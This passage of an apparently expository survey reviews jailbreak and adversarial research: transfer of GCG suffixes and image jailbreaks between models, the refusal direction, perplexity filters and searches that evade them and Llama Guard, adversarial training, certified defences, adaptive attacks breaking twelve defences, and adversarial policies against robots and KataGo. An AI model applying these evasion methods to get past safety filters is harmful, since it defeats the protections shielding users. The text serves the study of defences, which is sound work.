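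Across 20 models from three families, they tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. They asked how well a prompt's strength on one model, meaning its average score over ten replies, predicted whether it would work on another. For very similar models the prediction was always good. For dissimilar models it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. (This doesn't contradict the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw, because a suffix can lower the loss on a chosen opening without making the replies any more harmful.)

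So far this is a correlation, and similar models may have other things in common, such as equally weak safety training. Angell and colleagues then tried to increase similarity in three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained one model, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would not forget how to refuse. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100.

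After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than before, and so did GCG suffixes built on the student. The student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request, so it can't have copied the teacher's safety behaviour directly. This is good evidence that distillation increases transfer, but weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because the training also changed other things about the student. Similarity also jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not show the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer.

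### Suffixes that stayed with one model

Other researchers soon found that GCG suffixes transferred less well between models than the 2023 results suggested. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B lost much of their effect on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran a larger test on 13 open models. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on three combinations of source models, with three suffixes for each. A separate language model judged the replies, and they counted only the increase in harmful replies compared with the same requests without a suffix.

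Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the average increase was zero. Developers had trained these three with preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using comparisons between better and worse replies. Suffixes also failed to transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 13B version of the same model, in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

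Much of this failure came from the search rather than from transfer. Suffixes built directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes built for the 7B and 13B versions together, two had no effect on either, although each search could run for up to 24 hours. Suffixes that fail on the models they were built for are weak evidence about whether working ones would transfer.

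Transfer also depends on the target model. Meade and colleagues distilled their own student model by training the base Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests, the student gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time, almost as rarely as its teacher. But GCG reached a high success rate on the student within the first few steps, while the teacher was much harder and slower to attack. This limits the distillation hypothesis, because an attacker who searches on a fragile student may find weaknesses that its teacher doesn't have.

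Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). Suffixes built on Llama-3.2-1B, which is relatively hard to jailbreak, transferred better to the easier Qwen-2.5-3B than the other way round. A high transfer rate can therefore mean that the target is weak rather than that the two models share a particular flaw.

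Among newer models, attacks transfer much better within a model family than between families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) built GCG suffixes for prompt injection on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven others. It measured transfer only in cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. Other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, followed the injected instructions about 22% to 36% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less than 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes meant to work on many tasks and 1.9% for those built for a single task.

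These rates could be low because the commercial models have learned different patterns from Qwen's, or because their developers have trained or filtered against such suffixes, which have been public since 2023. An outside tester can't tell which explanation is correct, or use either to predict how the models would fare against a search run directly on them.

Two models may have something in common even when an attack fails to transfer between them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a suffix from one model can be a useful starting point for a search on another. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, argue that gibberish fails to transfer because it is overfitted to one model, and that coherent text does better because different models interpret it similarly.

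### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Attacks through images are easy to build when the attacker has the model's weights. If they transferred as well as attacks on classifiers do, any commercial chatbot that accepts pictures would be at risk. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether they transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models. Each model had an image encoder, a language model and a connector, which is a small trained network that passes information from the encoder to the language model.

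One study attacked 30 vision-language models one at a time, searching for a single picture that would make the model comply with many harmful requests. The search succeeded every time, in fewer than 500 steps. None of the pictures worked on any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model.

Optimising against several models at once is a standard way to improve transfer, and Zou and colleagues used it for text. Schaeffer and colleagues later optimised images against groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

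To find any transfer at all, they had to use models that were nearly identical. Another language model scored how harmful and helpful the replies were:

- **Extra training data.** When two models began with identical components and one trained on additional data, a picture built on the first raised the second's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. On the first model itself the score was about 87.5%.
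- **Longer training.** A picture built on a model after one pass through its training data gave a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.
- **A different training procedure.** When one model trained its connector alone before training the language model as well, a picture built on the ordinary version did not transfer to it.

Attacking eight of these nearly identical models together produced images that worked almost perfectly on a ninth, unless the ninth was the one trained differently.

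One explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues is that the attacker has too much freedom, since there are far more possible pictures than 20-token suffixes. If a vast number of pictures jailbreak a given model, the search will stop at one that works on that model but needn't work on others. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because an attacker on an image classifier also has an enormous number of pictures to choose from, and those attacks often transfer. Part of the difference may be that any wrong label can count as a success against a classifier, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a long and specific kind of reply.

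Differences between connectors may also explain why an attack fails to transfer. Two models with the same encoder compute the same features from a picture, but their connectors turn those features into different embeddings. A picture optimised through one connector may therefore not work through another. The failure with the different training procedure fits this explanation well, because training the connector alone first gives it a different starting point for the main training.

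An attack aimed only at a shared encoder avoids this problem. If an attacker can make the encoder's output for one picture match its output for another, every model built on that encoder will process the two pictures identically, whatever its connector does. The label-free attack on image tokenizers by Bhagwatkar and colleagues also targeted only the encoder, but it was meant only to disrupt the encoder's output. To get a harmful reply from a chat model, the attacker needs an encoder output that leads the language model to produce one, and has to guess which output will do so if the attack doesn't use the language model.

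Schaeffer and colleagues found that every model they attacked directly was vulnerable, though almost no images made to attack other models worked on them. A tester who tried only those transferred images would have judged every model safe. Failed transfer is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe, and the low transfer rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 should be read with the same caution.

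### What a suffix does inside a model

A suffix that looks like gibberish to people may transfer because models find some meaning in it. Some suffixes are partly readable. One that Zou and colleagues found contains the words "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", which is close to the aim of the search. They had the impression that suffixes became more readable when the search covered more requests and models. Other suffixes had much less structure.

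*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the embedding of an adversarial string lay close to the embeddings of the text it was optimized to produce and of other sentences with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that the model treats the string as meaningful text and continues from there. This evidence is only a correlation, because a search for tokens that make some text more likely will tend to pick related tokens, whatever the model then does with them.

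More recently, researchers have studied activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer. They run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations at the last token for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get what is called the refusal direction. As Angell and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that several open models depend on this direction to refuse requests. When they removed it from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused even harmless requests. These causal interventions show that the direction helps control refusal, but they don't by themselves show that suffixes work by changing it.

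Ball and colleagues examined that question on four open models. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes, and then tried every suffix on the other requests. They measured how far each suffix moves the activations away from refusal (the push) and how far it moves them in all other directions (the orthogonal shift). As a simplified example, suppose the activations are two numbers, the first of which measures refusal. A suffix that changes them from (5, 2) to (1, 3) has a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 1.

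The push was the best predictor of success on most of the models. When it was the only predictor considered, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on a single model, but the push also predicted which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred in the other direction to analyse.

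The correlation is less surprising than it sounds because Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the model begins its reply, when it may already be on course to refuse or comply. Almost any suffix that prevents refusals would produce a large push at that point, however it worked.

To test for causation, they also changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push, ran it on Llama 3.2 and tested the suffixes on 20 requests. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% with the two strongest. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a much smaller test with only 29 successes before the change and 53 after. They also reworded requests to make the model's activations point more or less towards refusal, which had a weak effect in the expected direction. So the push probably helps cause success, but deliberately increasing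 it made much less difference than the correlations would suggest.

### Are suffixes like non-robust features?

The position of a model's activations along the refusal direction seems to meet the earlier definition of a non-robust feature. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a suffix can change it while the request stays the same. But the definition is easy to meet, since the output of any accurate classifier that an attacker can fool would also qualify.

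The theory for images makes a stronger claim, which is about the data. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues supports it by showing that the altered pixels help to predict labels in ordinary photographs. The equivalent claim for a suffix would be that its tokens predict, in ordinary text, that the right response is to comply. This is plausible for words about formatting or for "Sure", since they probably appear more often with harmless requests than with harmful ones. The evidence about the refusal direction and the similarity between models doesn't test this claim, because it describes what happens inside a model and not what the training text contains. A readable instruction also differs from the pixel patterns in that people can notice it.

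Angell and colleagues' distillation result is the best evidence that shared training can produce shared weaknesses in text models, as the image theory predicts. The image jailbreaks fit that theory less well. An image built using one model lost most of its effect on that model after two more passes through the same training data, though the model still had the same components. Any patterns in the data were still there to learn, so the attack must have depended largely on details of the model that further training changed.

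## How defences fare with images and with text

A suffix from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) usually looks like gibberish, so a chatbot's developer can reject text that no ordinary user would write. Image classifiers have no equally simple defence, because an adversarial photograph still looks like an ordinary one. Researchers have proposed many detectors for adversarial images, but Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) recount in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that attackers have broken them even without access to the detector's weights.

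### Rejecting unreadable text

The usual measure of readability is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. The model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ))

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model chose among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probabilities are 1/1,000, 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, the perplexity is about 3,200.

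A filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. But averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short attack. If 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 3,000 follow 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 46. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches separately.

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain and colleagues tested two kinds of perplexity filter against it on five small chat models. One checked the whole prompt, and the other checked windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, while the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others. But on average the whole-prompt filter also rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. Jain and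 colleagues considered this too many to discard and suggested passing suspicious prompts to a second defence instead.

They then tried an adaptive attack, in which GCG also had to keep the perplexity low:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss for the target reply) + α · (log perplexity)

With α = 0.1, a 20-token attack succeeded 32% of the time and passed the windowed filter 17% of the time. Shortening it to 10 tokens raised these figures to 52% and 32%. With larger values of α, the attacks did worse than the harmful requests alone. An image attacker would expect little trouble from a second term in the loss, because an image has so many pixel values to adjust. Jain and colleagues thought the filter might have succeeded because the text searches of the time were weak.

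The second defence Jain and colleagues tested was paraphrasing. Some image defences pass a picture through a generative model to remove adversarial changes, and the text equivalent is to have another language model reword the prompt. When ChatGPT reworded the prompts, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without an adversarial suffix, but the quality of Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions dropped by about 10%. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights could probably bypass this defence, because Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made a Llama-2 paraphraser return a chosen string of ten adversarial tokens exactly.

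### Searches that stay readable

A perplexity filter changes the attacker's problem from finding any string that works to finding a readable one. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, designed a search for this problem. It replaces GCG's gradient with a diffusion language model, which fills blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. The search starts with 80 blanks and repeats these steps:

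1. Pick a quarter of the positions at random.
2. For each one, shortlist the 32 tokens that the diffusion model considers most likely there.
3. Draw about 64 of the 640 resulting candidates. If a candidate still has blanks, let the diffusion model fill them all at once.
4. Run the target model on each candidate, and keep the token that gives the lowest loss. The loss includes a penalty for perplexity.

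At the maximum of 800 steps, this takes about 51,000 evaluations of the target model, a fifth as many as GCG used in 2023. The attacker also has to run the diffusion model, and the search makes further runs to choose among the prompts that work.

Turbal and colleagues tested the search on 48 harmful requests, allowing an hour for each attack. Their filter rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than 90% of a sample of real user requests. The table gives success rates.

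| Target model | Plain request, no filter | GCG, no filter | GCG, with filter | Diffusion search, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.2% | 68.8% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 77.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0% | 70.8% |

The two Llama rows understate how well GCG works. Turbal and colleagues stored the models' weights at reduced precision to save memory, and GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose to 25% when they used normal precision. The Qwen and Mistral rows show the filter's effect more clearly, because GCG worked well on both models without the filter and never succeeded with it.

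Keeping prompts readable hinders the attacker only a little on these models. On Llama-3-8B, a search without the perplexity penalty produced prompts with an average perplexity of 949 instead of 78, and its success against the filter fell to 16.7%, so choosing likely-looking tokens isn't enough to get past the filter reliably without the penalty. Turbal and colleagues don't report how often those less readable prompts succeed without a filter, but the rate can't exceed 100%, so the penalty lowers unfiltered success by at most about 15 percentage points. An attack took 5 minutes on average on Mistral-7B and 37 minutes on Llama-3-70B. The attacker also needs the target model's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal.

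The search can also account for other filters. Llama Guard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe prompts, and a version with a billion weights blocked every attack that worked on Llama-3-8B when the search did not account for it. When the loss included Llama Guard's output, 87.5% of attacks both worked on Llama-3-8B and got past the filter. The search then took 27 minutes on average instead of 16.

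Attacks written by people or by other language models are already readable. In PAIR, for example, one language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. In the same tests, the perplexity filter blocked none of PAIR's successful attacks, though PAIR succeeded on at most 42% of requests to any of the four models.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training aims to fix the model itself. For image classifiers, the objective is

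min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change within the perturbation budget, and f_θ the classifier with weights θ. The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the worst allowed change to each training image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the classifier still labels the changed image correctly. Training alternates between the two because the worst change depends on the weights.

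The inner part has to need little computation because training repeats it constantly. According to Jain and colleagues, one to five gradient computations can be enough for an image, and even strong training schemes use fewer than ten. Geisler and colleagues point out that attacks like GCG need too much computation for this, at more than 100,000 model runs each. Attacking 1,000 training examples once would take under 10,000 gradient computations for images and more than 100 million model runs for text.

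To avoid this computation, Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts that people had written. Further training Alpaca, a small chat model, on data containing 20% such prompts lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but GCG still succeeded 95% of the time. When they also trained models to make the harmful replies less likely, the models repeated words such as "cannot" in response to almost every prompt.

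Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with an embedding attack. For each harmful request x, they take ten gradient steps to find a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful reply more likely. They then adjust the weights to lower

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | ordinary request)

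The first two terms teach the model to refuse despite the attack, and the third is meant to keep it useful. Each attack takes 20 forward and backward passes. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, takes 2,570, even with several shortcuts to save computation. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a whole training run takes at least 299 times less computation than with R2D2.

GCG became less successful on all the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained this way, even though the training never covers an actual token swap. It changes each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. In the earlier example with random embeddings, this would be at most 0.13, while two tokens were about 1.81 apart. When the researchers trained Gemma, a small model, in the same way but without the attacks, it became no more robust, so the attacks must have made the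 difference.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on altered embeddings can protect a model against adversarial suffixes. It proves that, for very simple transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships, allowing larger changes to the embeddings during training lowers an upper bound on the damage from a suffix. Chat models are much more complicated, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't explain their behaviour. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical work by Fu and colleagues which indicates that training directly on suffixes of one length protects against attacks of roughly the square of that length. If so, developers could train on short suffixes, which take less computation to find.

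### Which attacks the training stops

Embedding-based training worked well against GCG but much less reliably against rewording attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR still had high success rates on two of their trained models. *MixAT* (2025) retested the method on 40 harmful requests and compared it with several others. The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The column for any attack counts a request if it succeeded unchanged or with at least one of six attacks. The last column covers 250 harmless requests chosen to reveal excessive refusals.

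| Attacks used in training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Changes to embeddings | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewordings | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Changes to the embeddings of rewordings (MixAT) | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| The same, with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

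Training on changed embeddings stopped most GCG attacks but no PAIR attacks, while training on rewordings did roughly the reverse. Adversarial training for images is similarly known to protect mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a classifier trained against small pixel changes can still fail under other changes.

MixAT combines the two kinds of attack and does much better against the whole set. Adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training attacks helped further, but lengthened training from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of computing them afresh during training, raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%. With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

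PAIR's success rates are hard to reproduce. On Zephyr, another small chat model, Xhonneux and colleagues reported 40% after R2D2 training and 10% after training with their own method. *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, which reverses the order. For each training method, the two papers differ by 13 of the 40 requests, too many to be due to chance alone. PAIR's results depend on which language model writes the attacks and how many attempts it gets, which may explain the difference.

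The main drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that trained models refuse harmless requests. After training on changed embeddings, Llama-3-8B refused about half of them, though its score on a standard test of knowledge fell only from 60.8% to 58.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests can miss the problem because developers often run them without the markers that normally surround a user's message, and the model may refuse far more often when the markers are there. They also found that trained models reacted to the style of a request. The R2D2 model, for example, had partly learned to refuse commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please", and it complied with a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions.

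*SecPO* (2026) describes six configurations of embedding-based training against prompt injection on Llama-3.1-8B, none of which improved on training with a fixed set of text attacks. In one, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten cut the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%. But the model's scores also fell, from 45.2% to 25.9% on a hard knowledge test and from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics.

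The adversarially trained image tokenizer in an earlier section lost about six points of accuracy on unmodified pictures. That loss isn't directly comparable to a chatbot's, because a classifier has to label every picture and cannot refuse. Researchers can measure a classifier's loss with one accuracy figure, but they have to look for a chatbot's loss across many kinds of request.

### Defences with a guarantee

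Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack would fail. A certified defence does, for a stated set of changes. Rando and colleagues cite randomised smoothing as an example for images. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier gives this label with probability p, then no change with an L2 distance below

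σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

For p = 99% and σ = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the guaranteed L2 distance is 0.58. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows a change of only about 0.4 levels out of 255 if the attacker changes every value equally. A budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 distance of up to 12.2, about 21 times as far. The guarantee therefore covers only small changes, and more noise extends it only if the classifier can still recognise the pictures.

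Text has no equivalent of the slight noise that can be added to an image, but the defender of a chatbot can delete tokens. A defence called erase-and-check runs a filter for harmful requests on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If an attacker adds a suffix of d tokens or fewer to a request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened prompts is the original request, so the defence catches it. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it.

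Extending the guarantee requires more checks, and each check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defender runs 21 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt would have a 19% chance of being rejected. If the attacker may put the 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100, there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to delete 20 tokens, far too many to check. The guarantee also doesn't cover a reworded request that the filter fails to recognise.

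Other text defences borrow the idea of smoothing without such a proof. Xhonneux and colleagues mention one by Robey and colleagues, which Rando and colleagues list among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can quantify. They think certification worked for images because researchers had agreed on a bounded set of changes. Erase-and-check also depends on a bound, the length of the suffix, but someone writing a jailbreak has no reason to stay within it.

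### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Most developers of text defences test them in a weaker way, against a fixed list of known attacks or a standard search that takes no account of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes what happened when researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences adaptively. They used four kinds of attack:

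- **Gradient search** over tokens.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
- **Evolutionary search**, in which a language model edits the most promising attacks so far.
- **People**, more than 500 of them, in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of these defences.

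| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | 4 | 71% on one, above 90% on the rest |
| A hidden test for injected instructions | 2 | Above 80% on one, 95% on the other |

These rates come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a defence can do well on a fixed test and still fail against an adaptive attack. One model trained to resist prompt injection followed 2% of the injections in a standard set but 96% of those from the adaptive search. The 95% in the last row is for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and the rate was 76% without that knowledge.

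All three defences that relied on training used attacks prepared largely in advance. The researchers point out that this approach had also failed for images, where only training that computes new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness. Their results are therefore weak evidence about methods such as MixAT, which computes new attacks during training.

On a selected subset of the tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed. Still, a tester who relied on the search would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses that people found. With images, by contrast, a simple gradient attack finds adversarial examples far more reliably than any person could.

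### Whether text is the harder problem

Rando and colleagues conclude from comparisons like these that research on attacks and defences has got harder with language models. They argue that the problems are harder to define, because there is no formal test for a harmful reply and no natural limit on the attacker. The problems are also harder to solve, because token searches are inefficient and defences have no principle to build on. Evaluation is harder too, partly because a language model often judges the replies. If a defence filters replies with a similar model, the filter and the judge may miss the same harmful replies, which would make the defence look almost perfect. Developers of commercial models also change them without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. Rando and colleagues find these added difficulties especially worrying because even the well-defined problem of small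 pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade.

The newer searches weaken one part of this argument, Rando and colleagues' description of token search as close to random search. That description fit some results with GCG, but the diffusion search broke models on which GCG had almost no success within the same hour, and the search algorithms designed by AI agents reached far lower losses than earlier ones. Better searches help attackers, but they also make a tester's failure to find an attack more informative. They don't help with the other two difficulties, since someone still has to decide which inputs to allow and which replies to count.

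The earlier reply that suppressing certain outputs should be easier than getting every label right is open to objections. Rando and colleagues point out that users can split up a harmful request. They also doubt defences that look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's activations, because similar detectors for adversarial images failed. The results for Llama-3-8B suggest a further problem. After embedding-based training, the model complied with none of the 40 plain harmful requests, down from a quarter, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. A model can easily meet an unconditional prohibition by refusing too much, but to stay useful it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is again a classification problem.

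The argument is more convincing for a filter that checks the model's output, because an attacker can disguise a request more freely than the instructions the request is meant to produce. The 2026 test by Turbal and colleagues doesn't settle this, since it used Llama Guard to check only the prompts.

Others argue that no single defence has to be perfect if several together make a successful attack unlikely. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users, but object that secrecy and complexity prevent outsiders from testing them properly. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attacks got through combinations of filters, and says filters are useful mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

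These results concern layers that inspect text, not layers that limit the number of attempts. Suspending an account after 100 suspicious prompts would stop the diffusion search, which may need 51,000 evaluations, unless the attacker could run the search on another model and transfer the result. Turbal and colleagues say they did not test rate limits, automated monitoring or human review. The evidence against stacked filters is therefore much stronger than the evidence against layered systems in general.

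The last reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but say we can infer little from it about the worst case, and that most models still produce harmful responses under attack. The 2026 results partly support both sides. The diffusion search took about three times as long on Llama-3-8B as on Mistral-7B, an older model, and succeeded somewhat less often. But Qwen-2.5-7B is newer than Llama 3 and was easier to attack, so a developer's choices probably matter more than a model's release date.

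All of these open models are about two years old, and the evidence on recent commercial models is indirect. The low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier are for transferred suffixes, not for a direct search. The choice of search can matter a lot. On Llama-3-70B, plain requests and GCG each succeeded on 2 of the 48 harmful requests, while the diffusion search, given the same hour, succeeded on 34.

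## Attacks on game players and agents

Attacks are easier to test in games than on chatbots because the rules define which moves an attacker may make and determine who won without a judge. Moves in board games are also discrete, so these games can show whether an attacker needs small continuous changes.

Early attacks on game-playing networks altered the images the networks received. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested this on programs playing four Atari video games. Programs trained with each of the three learning algorithms tested were vulnerable, and a change designed for one program also interfered with others trained for the same task. But the attacker has to tamper with the victim's screen images, which an ordinary opponent cannot do.

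### An opponent trained against one victim

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can only play the game. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations, in practice a neural network. An adversarial policy is one that an attacker trains to beat a particular victim using legal actions.

The attacker keeps the victim's weights fixed, so the victim becomes part of the attacker's environment and the two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's network tries out actions and receives a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. Training makes the actions that led to wins more likely. Gleave and colleagues needed to see only the victim's actions, so this is a black-box attack.

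The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which programs learn by playing against earlier versions of each other. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial one won 86%. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker had trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim.

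A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of these games, so strange behaviour alone did not cause the falls. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

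The method worked less well when the adversary had to stay upright. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim received only 15 numbers describing the adversary's position, compared with 24 in the humanoid game, which would fit the theories that link vulnerability to the number of inputs. But four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, so the comparison is weak evidence for those theories.

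Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had. It won by tripping the runner, so the defence may have removed the original confusion and left a more ordinary weakness.

These robots have continuous observations and continuous actions, and a slight change in a leg's movement can make one fall. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need direct control of the victim's inputs, but it doesn't show whether discrete moves would be enough.

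### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses this network to search ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

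Wang and colleagues gave their attacker what they call grey-box access: it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. Their adversary looked ahead by using its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so they started training against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they switched to stronger versions and later gave KataGo more search.

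Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, a Go program. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained a few of the adversary's stones. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

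They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table gives its results against the original, unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
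|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

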